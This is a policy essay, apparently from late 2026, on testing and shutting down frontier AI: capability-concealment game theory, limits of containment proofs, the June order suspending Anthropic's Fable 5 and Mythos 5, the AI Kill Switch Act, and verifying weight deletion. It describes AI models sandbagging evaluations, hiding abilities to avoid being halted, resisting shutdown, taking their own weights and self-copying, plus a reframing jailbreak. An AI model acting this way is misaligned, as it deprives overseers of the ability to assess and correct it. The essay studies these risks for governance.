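Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few models are over the threshold. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 models take a test and 50 of them (5%) are over the threshold. The test catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It then flags 40 models that are over the threshold and 95 that aren't, so only about 30% of the 135 flagged models are over it.

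Now suppose that models over the threshold conceal their ability, and the test catches only 40% of them.

| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 80% | Concealment cuts this to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold and flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Over the threshold and missed | 10 | 30 |
| Under the threshold and flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Under the threshold and cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Share of flagged models that are over | About 30% | About 17% |
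| Missed models as a share of all models | 1% | 3% |

In general, if b is the share of models over the threshold, s the share of those that the test catches, and f the rate of false alarms, the chance that a flagged model is really over is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

The answer depends heavily on b, the share of models over the line, which nobody knows for frontier models. If b were one half, about 89% of the models flagged by the original test would be over the line, but the test would also fail to flag some models that were over it, amounting to a tenth of all models.

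Under the earlier rule for acting on uncertain evidence, if shutting down a harmless model is half as bad as leaving a dangerous one running, people should wait until they are about 33% sure a model is dangerous before shutting it down. At 30%, a single flag falls just short, but it easily justifies extra monitoring and a second test. If the second test were equally accurate and made its errors independently, it would flag about 32 of the 40 dangerous models and 9 or 10 of the 95 harmless ones. A model flagged by both tests would then have about a 77% chance of being dangerous.

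Concealment also undermines the second test. Repeating a test helps when its errors are random, but a model that can recognise and fool one test can probably fool a similar one, in which case the testers get the same wrong result twice.

Concealment also weakens the incentive to comply. If every flag leads to a shutdown, a model that crosses the threshold has an 80% chance of being shut down and a model that stays below it has a 10% chance, a gap of 70 percentage points. If concealment cuts detection to 40%, the gap shrinks to 30 points, which is small enough that a gain worth half the value of continued operation would justify crossing.

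### Why a capable model might hide its ability

Researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests, and OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations than it had found with GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when a model would have reason to hide its ability without anyone telling it to. The result, his Proposition 6, is part of a longer argument about how people lose bargaining power as AI improves. It comes from a small game:

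1. Chance makes the AI highly capable with probability μ. Separately, chance makes it misaligned with probability π, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want.
2. A highly capable AI either shows its ability or hides it, and hiding costs it ζ. A weak AI can only look weak.
3. If the AI hides, the evaluation catches it with probability η, and humans then see that it is highly capable. Otherwise it looks weak.
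4. Humans see the result and either halt the AI or let it continue.

If humans halt the AI, everyone gets zero, apart from any loss from hiding. If they let it continue, the AI gets V, and humans gain M from a weak AI, gain A from a capable, aligned one, and get a negative payoff B from a capable, misaligned one.

Mohseni assumes that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because the expected payoff from letting it run, (1 − π)A + πB, is below zero. Here π is the probability that a highly capable AI is misaligned, A is the payoff if it is aligned, and B is the payoff if it is misaligned. The expected payoff can be negative even if most capable AIs are harmless. As an invented example, suppose four in five are aligned and each brings a benefit of 10, while the fifth does damage of 90. The average payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so humans would halt them all.

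He also assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common. If they were, a weak result would no longer reassure anyone, because it would too often come from a capable AI in hiding. The limit is

μ ≤ M / (M + (1 − η) × |(1 − π)A + πB|).

With the same benefit of 5 from each weak AI and the same 30% chance of catching a hider, this comes to 5 / (5 + 0.7 × 10), or about 42%.

The rest follows by working out what each side does, given what the other does. Humans halt after a strong result, because it tells them that the AI is highly capable. They let the AI continue after a weak result, because most weak results come from weak AIs. A capable AI therefore gets nothing if it shows its ability. If it hides, it escapes detection with probability 1 − η and continues, so on average it gets (1 − η)V − ζ. Hiding pays whenever

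ζ < (1 − η)V.

Mohseni proves that when this holds, every highly capable AI hides its ability in every equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its strategy, and humans draw sensible conclusions from what they see. If V is 100 and testers catch 30% of hiders, an AI gains by hiding as long as the cost of hiding is less than 70. If the cost is 5, testers would have to catch at least 95% of hiders to remove the incentive.

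Aligned AIs hide their ability for the same reason. Humans can't tell them apart from misaligned ones, so an aligned AI that shows its ability is also halted. In Mohseni's game, an aligned AI may have even more reason to hide, because it also values the good it would do for people by continuing. A model that could help cure a disease, for instance, would take into account the patients it could no longer help if it were halted. Catching an AI hiding its ability therefore shows that it is capable, but not that it is misaligned.

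The game gives aligned and misaligned AIs the same penalty, ζ, for hiding their ability, but an AI that shares human values might object strongly to deceiving its overseers. Its ζ would then be very high, and it would show its ability. Under a binding rule to halt every highly capable AI, people would therefore halt the honest ones and keep running the ones that hid.

Mohseni also assumes that a halted AI loses all the value of continuing, but suspension could be much milder. Suppose that a halted AI keeps a fraction w of that value because people preserve its weights and may restart it after a review. Hiding is then worthwhile only if ζ is below (1 − η)(1 − w)V. With V at 100, a 30% chance of detection (η = 0.3) and w at 0.9, the limit drops from 70 to 7. Preserving weights could therefore lead an AI to behave more honestly in evaluations, provided that it has good reason to expect the restart.

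Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt an AI shouldn't depend on capability alone. If humans would keep a highly capable AI that had also given good evidence of alignment, it could show its ability without being halted, so an aligned AI would have less reason to hide what it can do. The draft rule proposed earlier for ending a model fits this advice, because it depends on what the model has done.

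Alignment is at least as hard to test as capability. METR took some reassurance from Sol's visible misbehaviour, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result alone doesn't show whether the developer fixed the problem or the model got better at hiding it.

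A conduct rule also fails for models whose first offence could leave humans unable to enforce it, and Mohseni's result applies to the capability limit that would replace it. That limit should rely partly on measurements the AI can't influence, such as the computing power used to train it. These are crude, but a model can't lower them by doing badly on a test.

### Can any procedure be certain?

Better tests might reduce these errors, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure could eliminate them. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this correctly in every case. The usual argument starts by assuming that such a procedure exists. Someone could then write a program that uses the procedure to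 predict its own behavior and does the opposite. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so the procedure would be wrong in either case.

The proof about harm has four steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.
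2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program reaches its harmful part only if T stops. So it harms people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Ask Harm about the new program. Its answer also reveals whether T stops. Since no procedure can reveal that for every T and I, Harm can't exist.

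"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could take some harmful action. Deciding whether such a machine is safe would therefore mean solving a problem that no algorithm can solve in every case. The paper adds that Rice's theorem, a related result from 1953, also applies to the property of displaying superintelligence, so people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. That would rule out a perfect test for either harm or a capability threshold.

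The logic works, but the conclusion is narrower than it sounds. It concerns a single procedure that has to be right about all possible programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge, and a program that prints one word and stops is easy. Regulators have to judge a few dozen frontier models, not every program that anyone could write. Real systems also run for a limited time on machines with limited memory. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour, so the proof has no purchase on a system that people always switch off after an hour. (The system could still do harm within the hour, but that is an ordinary engineering problem.)

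The proof also depends on a demanding definition of success. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The proof doesn't apply to a checker that may also block harmless programs. Such a checker approves a program only when it can show that the program is safe, and it rejects everything else. The simplest version rejects every program, so it never approves a dangerous one, but it is useless.

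More useful checkers exist for narrow jobs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, which engineers have used in train scheduling. They say it works only for very restricted programs and so can't help with a superintelligence, which would need the state of the world as its input. But people could sometimes check an AI's output instead of the AI. A short program can confirm that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same track at once, however complicated the system that wrote it. Most of what people want from AI, such as running a company or advising a minister, has no such check.

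The paper also accepts that approximate methods can help with problems of this kind, though they make some errors. The serious obstacle today is more practical. The theorem assumes a precise definition of harm, and nobody has produced one for a neural network that talks to millions of people.

A checker that rejects every model it can't clear also has a drawback for conditional tolerance. It lowers the chance of missing a dangerous model but shuts down more harmless ones. At the extreme, every model is shut down regardless of how it behaves, so none has a reason to comply. Since nobody can prove that a current frontier model is harmless, a strict version of the rule would shut them all down. Any version that lets some of them run has to accept evidence short of proof, which makes it very important who collects that evidence.

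### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They can see the training records, run versions of the model without safeguards and read the logs of its use inside the company, but they also profit when a model passes. OpenAI does report unwelcome results. Mowshowitz notes that it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyber and is the first model it has released that meets High for AI self-improvement. However, as with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI responded to the findings by strengthening safeguards and releasing the model, so it gave up fairly little by reporting them.

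Outside testers have less at stake, but they depend on the developer for access. To evaluate Sol, METR got both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's updated answers to some key questions. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

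METR says that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". There is no sign that OpenAI abused its position, but the absence of bad findings is weaker evidence when a company can suppress them.

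Money is a smaller worry in METR's case. According to the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the group has about 30 people and gets most of its funding from private philanthropies. The big AI companies don't pay it, but they give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models. METR's need to be invited back may matter more. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the group may skip some releases entirely because of its limited capacity.

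Testers can learn more if they work inside the company. After evaluating Sol, METR argued that finding out whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring takes deep access to internal systems, which a conventional test before release doesn't provide. METR had such access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including internal test scores, data on training and interviews with the people who build the models.

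METR had better terms than in June, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted extensively, removing much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers.

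That is a legitimate concern, especially when the subject is how to build better AI faster. As a result, METR saw far more than outsiders usually do but could show the public only part of it. METR says readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Anthropic's rivals also have to rely on METR's judgment if they want to know whether Anthropic has crossed its own line.

Rapid AI progress is a further difficulty. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about half during an 11-week investigation, so the company may already have moved on to a stronger model by the time the report comes out.

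California is considering a more formal arrangement. Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. In the autumn of 2026, a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license these bodies, which the panel calls independent verification organizations. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke a verifier's licence if it wasn't independent enough or lacked technical expertise. The panel also suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to verifiers, instead of letting AI companies hire their own.

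Assignment would deal with much of the soft pressure that Saurous described, because a verifier would no longer need the company's goodwill to get its next job. But the verifier would still need a legal right to see the training records and publish what it found. The state would also need enough qualified people to staff several such bodies, and the best-known one has about 30.

Licensing a verifier also doesn't settle how to treat an uncertain result. Suppose a licensed body had examined Anthropic and reported METR's result, a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times against a threshold of 2. The company would fail if it had to prove it was below the threshold, because the true figure could be 3, but it would pass if the state had to prove it was above, because the figure could be 1.3. The law would therefore have to specify beforehand which side bears the burden of proof.

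## Who may order an AI shut down?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its most capable models. The burden of proof fell on the company, which had to argue its case after the order, while both models were out of use worldwide. The department relied on export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, because no American law deals with stopping a dangerous AI. Several bills in Congress would create such a law.

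### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, whereas Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Three days after the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

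This was a partial suspension. Anthropic kept the weights and continued running its other models, and the order let its American staff use Fable and Mythos inside the company. An order like this can keep a model away from people who might misuse it, but it would do little to stop a model that was trying to escape from its developer's computers.

The government was worried about misuse. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration issued the order only after Anthropic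 refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It says the government gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. According to CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, Anthropic also says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaw, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including much weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

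Anthropic also showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. The researchers had given the models code containing known flaws and others they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but went ahead when they told it to "fix this code". Programmers who defend systems make that request every day, and Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity.

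Anthropic ran the tests and chose the expert, so this evidence is not neutral. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, also examined Fable's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both the original and the later version extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. And if weaker models on the market could do the same thing, cutting off Fable barely reduced the danger.

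### How the order ended

The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let Mythos return to a group of American organisations, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and customers got Fable back the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. In a letter quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.

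The remedy doesn't match the restriction very well, because the order restricted access by nationality and the new classifier applies to all users alike. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Export law seems to have been the most readily available tool for a problem that had little to do with exports.

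The episode is a mixed test of the promise in conditional tolerance. The government let the models return once Anthropic had made a fix, so a suspended model can come back. But the government had restricted Fable three days after its release, even though American and British testers had examined it beforehand, so cooperation gave little protection. As part of getting the models back, Anthropic also made commitments about models that didn't exist yet. Anthropic presents these partly as its own proposals, but they resemble the pattern that Pauly found in nuclear bargaining, where a coercer wins one concession and asks for more.

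### Whether Commerce had the authority

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order was an "is informed" letter. The department can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation needed for a new rule. The department threatened civil and criminal penalties in this letter, News Times (2026) reported.

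Lutnick cited two provisions. One covers uses by the military intelligence services of a short list of countries, and the other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence users in China or Russia could deploy the models. Yet the order applied to every foreign national, so even a Canadian nurse needed a licence.

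It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable gets answers without ever seeing the weights. The regulator has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology isn't a release.

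Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagree about whether they did. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't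 cover it.

Nobody resolved these doubts while the order was in force. On 18 June, members of Congress sent a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the emerging-technology provision requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law hadn't required one (S&P Global, 2026).

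A government can stop a frontier model for 18 days on doubtful legal authority, because the developer will probably obey the order before contesting it. That makes the threat of a shutdown quite credible to developers. It does much less to assure them that following the rules will keep a model running, since no company could have worked out from the export rules in May how to avoid the order.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

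The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give companies more warning. It would apply to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company would be covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. A developer that only publishes its model's weights may fall outside them because it isn't selling access.

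The bill does not make clear whether it covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. But the bill uses that requirement to define a covered company, and it defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power. If OpenAI qualified as a covered company because of a model it already sells, the bill might also cover a new model it was still testing. This matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

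The Secretary can issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
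- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, undermining its monitoring and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Nearly all of these rules are about conduct, and a model could in principle follow them. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion produces some odd results.

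| What happens | Would it be a covered incident? |
|---|---|
| Researchers get round a model's safeguards, as they did with Fable 5 | Probably not, because they did it in testing |
| Agents leave a test and break into another company, as at Hugging Face | Arguable, because the breach began in a test |
| A model deliberately does badly on an evaluation | No, because this happens in testing |
| A test shows that a model could design a new weapon | No, because the model hasn't done anything yet |
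| An agent in ordinary use switches off its own monitoring | Yes |

The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach, which is awkward because that incident prompted it. The sponsors could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that the agents had left any such environment when they broke into another company. A lawyer for the developer would answer that the exclusion's other category, "other structured testing", has no such limit. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects anything outside the test.

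Concealment is a bigger gap, because a model has the strongest incentive to hide its ability during an evaluation. The exclusion exists so that testers can provoke bad behaviour without setting off a federal emergency, but the bill could have treated a finding of concealment as grounds for a second, independent test.

In ordinary use, the definition may instead be too broad. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the test that shows the program is broken. The agent has pursued a goal that its operator didn't intend, so on a literal reading it has caused a "loss-of-control scenario". Only the requirement that the response be proportionate to the incident protects against an absurd order.

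### The order, the appeal and the fine

The Secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would carry out the order on its own machines. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not get a way to shut the AI down directly.

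The measures range from blocking particular accounts to shutting the system down. The bill also calls on the Secretary to consider milder steps, such as disabling a single ability or moving customers to an earlier version of the model, when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The Secretary must take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A hospital that used the model to schedule operations, for example, would need a backup before the model stopped.

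Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused, and the order stays in force throughout. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be for either the order or the refusal.

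The maximum fine for defying an order, $20 million a day, is severe for the smallest companies covered but not for the largest. A company that earns $36.5 billion a year from one model earns $100 million a day. If an order stopped all of that income, obeying would cost the company five times the maximum fine. The real sanction for such a company is a court order to comply, which the Attorney General can request.

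The Secretary audits the company's compliance and must report to Congress on each order. The public would see little of the evidence, because the bill exempts the companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws. Another clause forgives any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of finding it. Read literally, this clause could excuse a company whose off switch failed in an emergency.

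The bill provides for stopping a model but not for destroying it, because a company under an order must preserve the weights. The company must also keep telemetry, the operating records that investigators would need. But the bill doesn't specify how long the company must keep the weights, what would justify a restart or who would approve it, and an order has no expiry date. A stopped model could therefore stay in storage indefinitely without any finding that it was too dangerous to run or any way to show that it had become safe.

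### The rival bills

The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, and there is no sign that it has moved since. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise it would lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a better position, because in January he joins the leadership of a House that his party will control.

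The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), also introduced on 23 July, would let the Commerce Secretary act before any incident had occurred. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill could therefore cover a model whose first incident might be catastrophic, a case that the AI Kill Switch Act mostly misses. However, an official would have to predict a disaster instead of establishing that something had happened. Licensed independent organisations would assess the companies, which might give the Secretary better evidence than a competitor's complaint.

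Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The main obstacle is a dispute over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject any bill that prevents states from going beyond federal rules. On 19 November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later she hadn't released the text.

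In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. The ban depends only on capability, so a model above the threshold would be prohibited however it behaved. The threshold is also vague, because AI already beats people at some mental tasks and fails at others that a child can do. Another September proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling AI agents. As WLRN describes it, the bill contains no power to order a shutdown.

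### California and Europe

California has no power to order an AI shut down today, but in November 2026 the panel that advised Governor Newsom recommended giving the state that power. Under its proposal, the state would need evidence of the danger and have to use the least restrictive measure that addressed it. The order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it.

The "least restrictive" test is stricter than the federal bill's "proportionate" test. A worldwide suspension might be proportionate to a serious jailbreak, but officials who had to choose the least restrictive measure would first have to consider whether a better filter would be enough. A better filter ended the dispute over Fable. If such a test had been in force, Anthropic could at least have asked a court why its customers had to lose the model for 18 days while its engineers built that filter. But if Congress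 passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, there would be a fight over whether California could still adopt the power.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

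The Commission has held these powers only since August 2026, and there seems to be no public case of it using them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for a recall. The power also concerns the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep running it in Virginia. The Commission can therefore protect European customers without shutting the model down.

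Britain's powers are closer to those Commerce used. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that British export law could cover AI software, although the law's main purpose is to stop risky technology leaving the country. A member of Parliament has proposed amending forthcoming legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence

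Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. But public support for action doesn't resolve Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that kill-switch proposals are too vague. The AI Kill Switch Act names who decides and lists the measures, but its definition of when an order is justified is broad enough to include a misbehaving coding assistant.

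Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that Washington should have the power at all. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion straight away. The bill gives a company up to 15 days to report an incident, which supports his point, because an attack by AI agents may be over in hours. Lieu argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, so developers must have a working off switch and the government must have clear authority to order its use. The duty to maintain the switch is the stronger part of Lieu's case, because a developer with a tested switch can use it within minutes. The federal order is then needed only if the developer can't see the danger or won't act on it.

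Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power, and the June order is some evidence for his view. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparably capable models. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but nobody outside the government could rule it out. A developer that suspects officials of retaliating has less reason to believe that good behaviour will protect it.

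The best reply to Thierer is that officials already have such a power and used it without any standard written for AI. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic wants this too, and two days before the letter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block models that a third party had found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The AI Kill Switch Act would only partly do what Amodei asked. It requires no outside assessment before an order, and it lets a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss make the decision. It also leaves export law unchanged, so Commerce could still send the same letter after the bill passed.

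Congress may be too slow. Obernolte himself calls the process "frustratingly slow", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. The delay is a problem because officials will meanwhile use whatever old law is available. The administration also asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, and OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

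Thierer also objects that a legal minimum becomes "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies meet it and stop competing to do better. That can happen, especially with rules that reward paperwork. The objection is less persuasive for an off switch. Customers choose a model for its price and ability, and few would pay extra for a supplier that could cut them off faster, so a rule would suppress little competition.

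A wrongful shutdown can also do serious harm. An opinion writer argues in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that the switch itself would bring about catastrophe. The damage in June was smaller, but allies lost a tool they were using to protect their networks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a French presidential candidate who warned that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight". Foreign governments had no say in the order and no right to appeal it. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't give them either, because it lets only the company ask for reconsideration.

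These objections suggest that harsher measures should require stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that acting against a dangerous model avoids 100 units of harm. Under the earlier rule, a slowdown that would do 5 units of harm if the model were harmless requires about a 5% probability that the model is dangerous. A two-week suspension that would do 25 units requires 20%, and an indefinite shutdown that would do 100 requires 50%. The AI Kill Switch Act provides measures of increasing severity but doesn't require stronger evidence for the harsher ones. An official who "determines" that an incident has occurred can order the harshest measure first, subject only to the requirement of proportion.

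Who decides could change in the same way. An official could order a suspension of a week or two on limited evidence, because someone has to be able to act overnight. To extend it, the government would have to persuade a court, using findings from testers independent of both the company and the department. This rule would have forced Commerce to produce its evidence against Fable by the end of June.

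The expiry date of a shutdown order is dangerous if the court is slow and the model is a threat, because the model would restart by default. Congress could reverse that default for the worst conduct, so that a model that had resisted a shutdown or tried to take its own weights would stay off until the developer showed that it had fixed the problem. In a case like Fable's, where the complaint was about what users might do with the model, the government would have to justify each extra week of the shutdown.

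## Can a shutdown be carried out and shown to be complete?

A developer can stop a model that runs only on machines it controls, and the June order showed that it can do so quickly. Showing that no copy survives is much harder, especially once someone outside the company has the weights. It is hardest if the model is copying itself.

### Following an order through the company

If the government orders a developer to shut down a model it offers over the internet, the developer's staff first stop accepting requests from customers, who reach the model through a website or their own software. Any cloud company that also sells the model must cut off its own customers separately. The developer's employees may still have access, as Anthropic's American staff did in June, and so may any agents they have running inside the company.

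Closing access doesn't end the instances that are already running. An agent halfway through a three-day task can continue without another message from its user. Engineers have to stop every running copy and turn off the software that replaces copies when they fail. Customers may have to act too. Axios reports that the software company Salesforce has a tool that lets a customer's operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. Even then, a program that an agent wrote and installed earlier may keep running without the model.

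If the developer refuses to obey a shutdown order, or its engineers have lost control of their own accounts, the owner of the data centre can cut off the computing power. This may also shut down other models running on the same machines, and it does not affect machines that the developer rents elsewhere. Turning off a machine also leaves the files on its disks.

After a shutdown, the weights are still in storage. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them, and its security staff would need to seal the file so that nobody could restart the model without permission. If they were ordered to delete the model instead, they would first have to decide what counts as the model. Developers save many versions during training and make others that are cheaper to run or adapted to particular customers. An order that named only the released version would leave nearly identical versions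 intact.

Backups of a model are made to survive accidents, so they also survive the deletion of the original. The staff who manage them have to find and erase each one, including any kept offline. Cloud partners may also hold copies. The developer can tell them to delete these and ask for written confirmation, but it usually can't search their storage. A forgotten backup does nothing on its own, but someone could use it to restore the model.

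### When copies are outside the company

A complete deletion becomes less likely with each additional copy of the weights. Suppose the developer and its partners hold ten copies, and each deletion independently has a 99% chance of success. The chance that all ten are gone is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Suppose a thief has also put three copies on machines elsewhere. Investigators search once a month, and each search has a 40% chance of finding any particular copy. After six searches, the chance that they have found a given copy is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%, and the chance that they have found all three is 87%. The chance that these three copies and the developer's ten have all been removed is about 78%.

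In the third case, the model has put the three copies there itself, and each copy that a search misses makes one more before the next search. Let xₙ be the chance that a copy and all its descendants are gone after n searches. Then

xₙ₊₁ = 0.4 + 0.6 × xₙ², with x₀ = 0,

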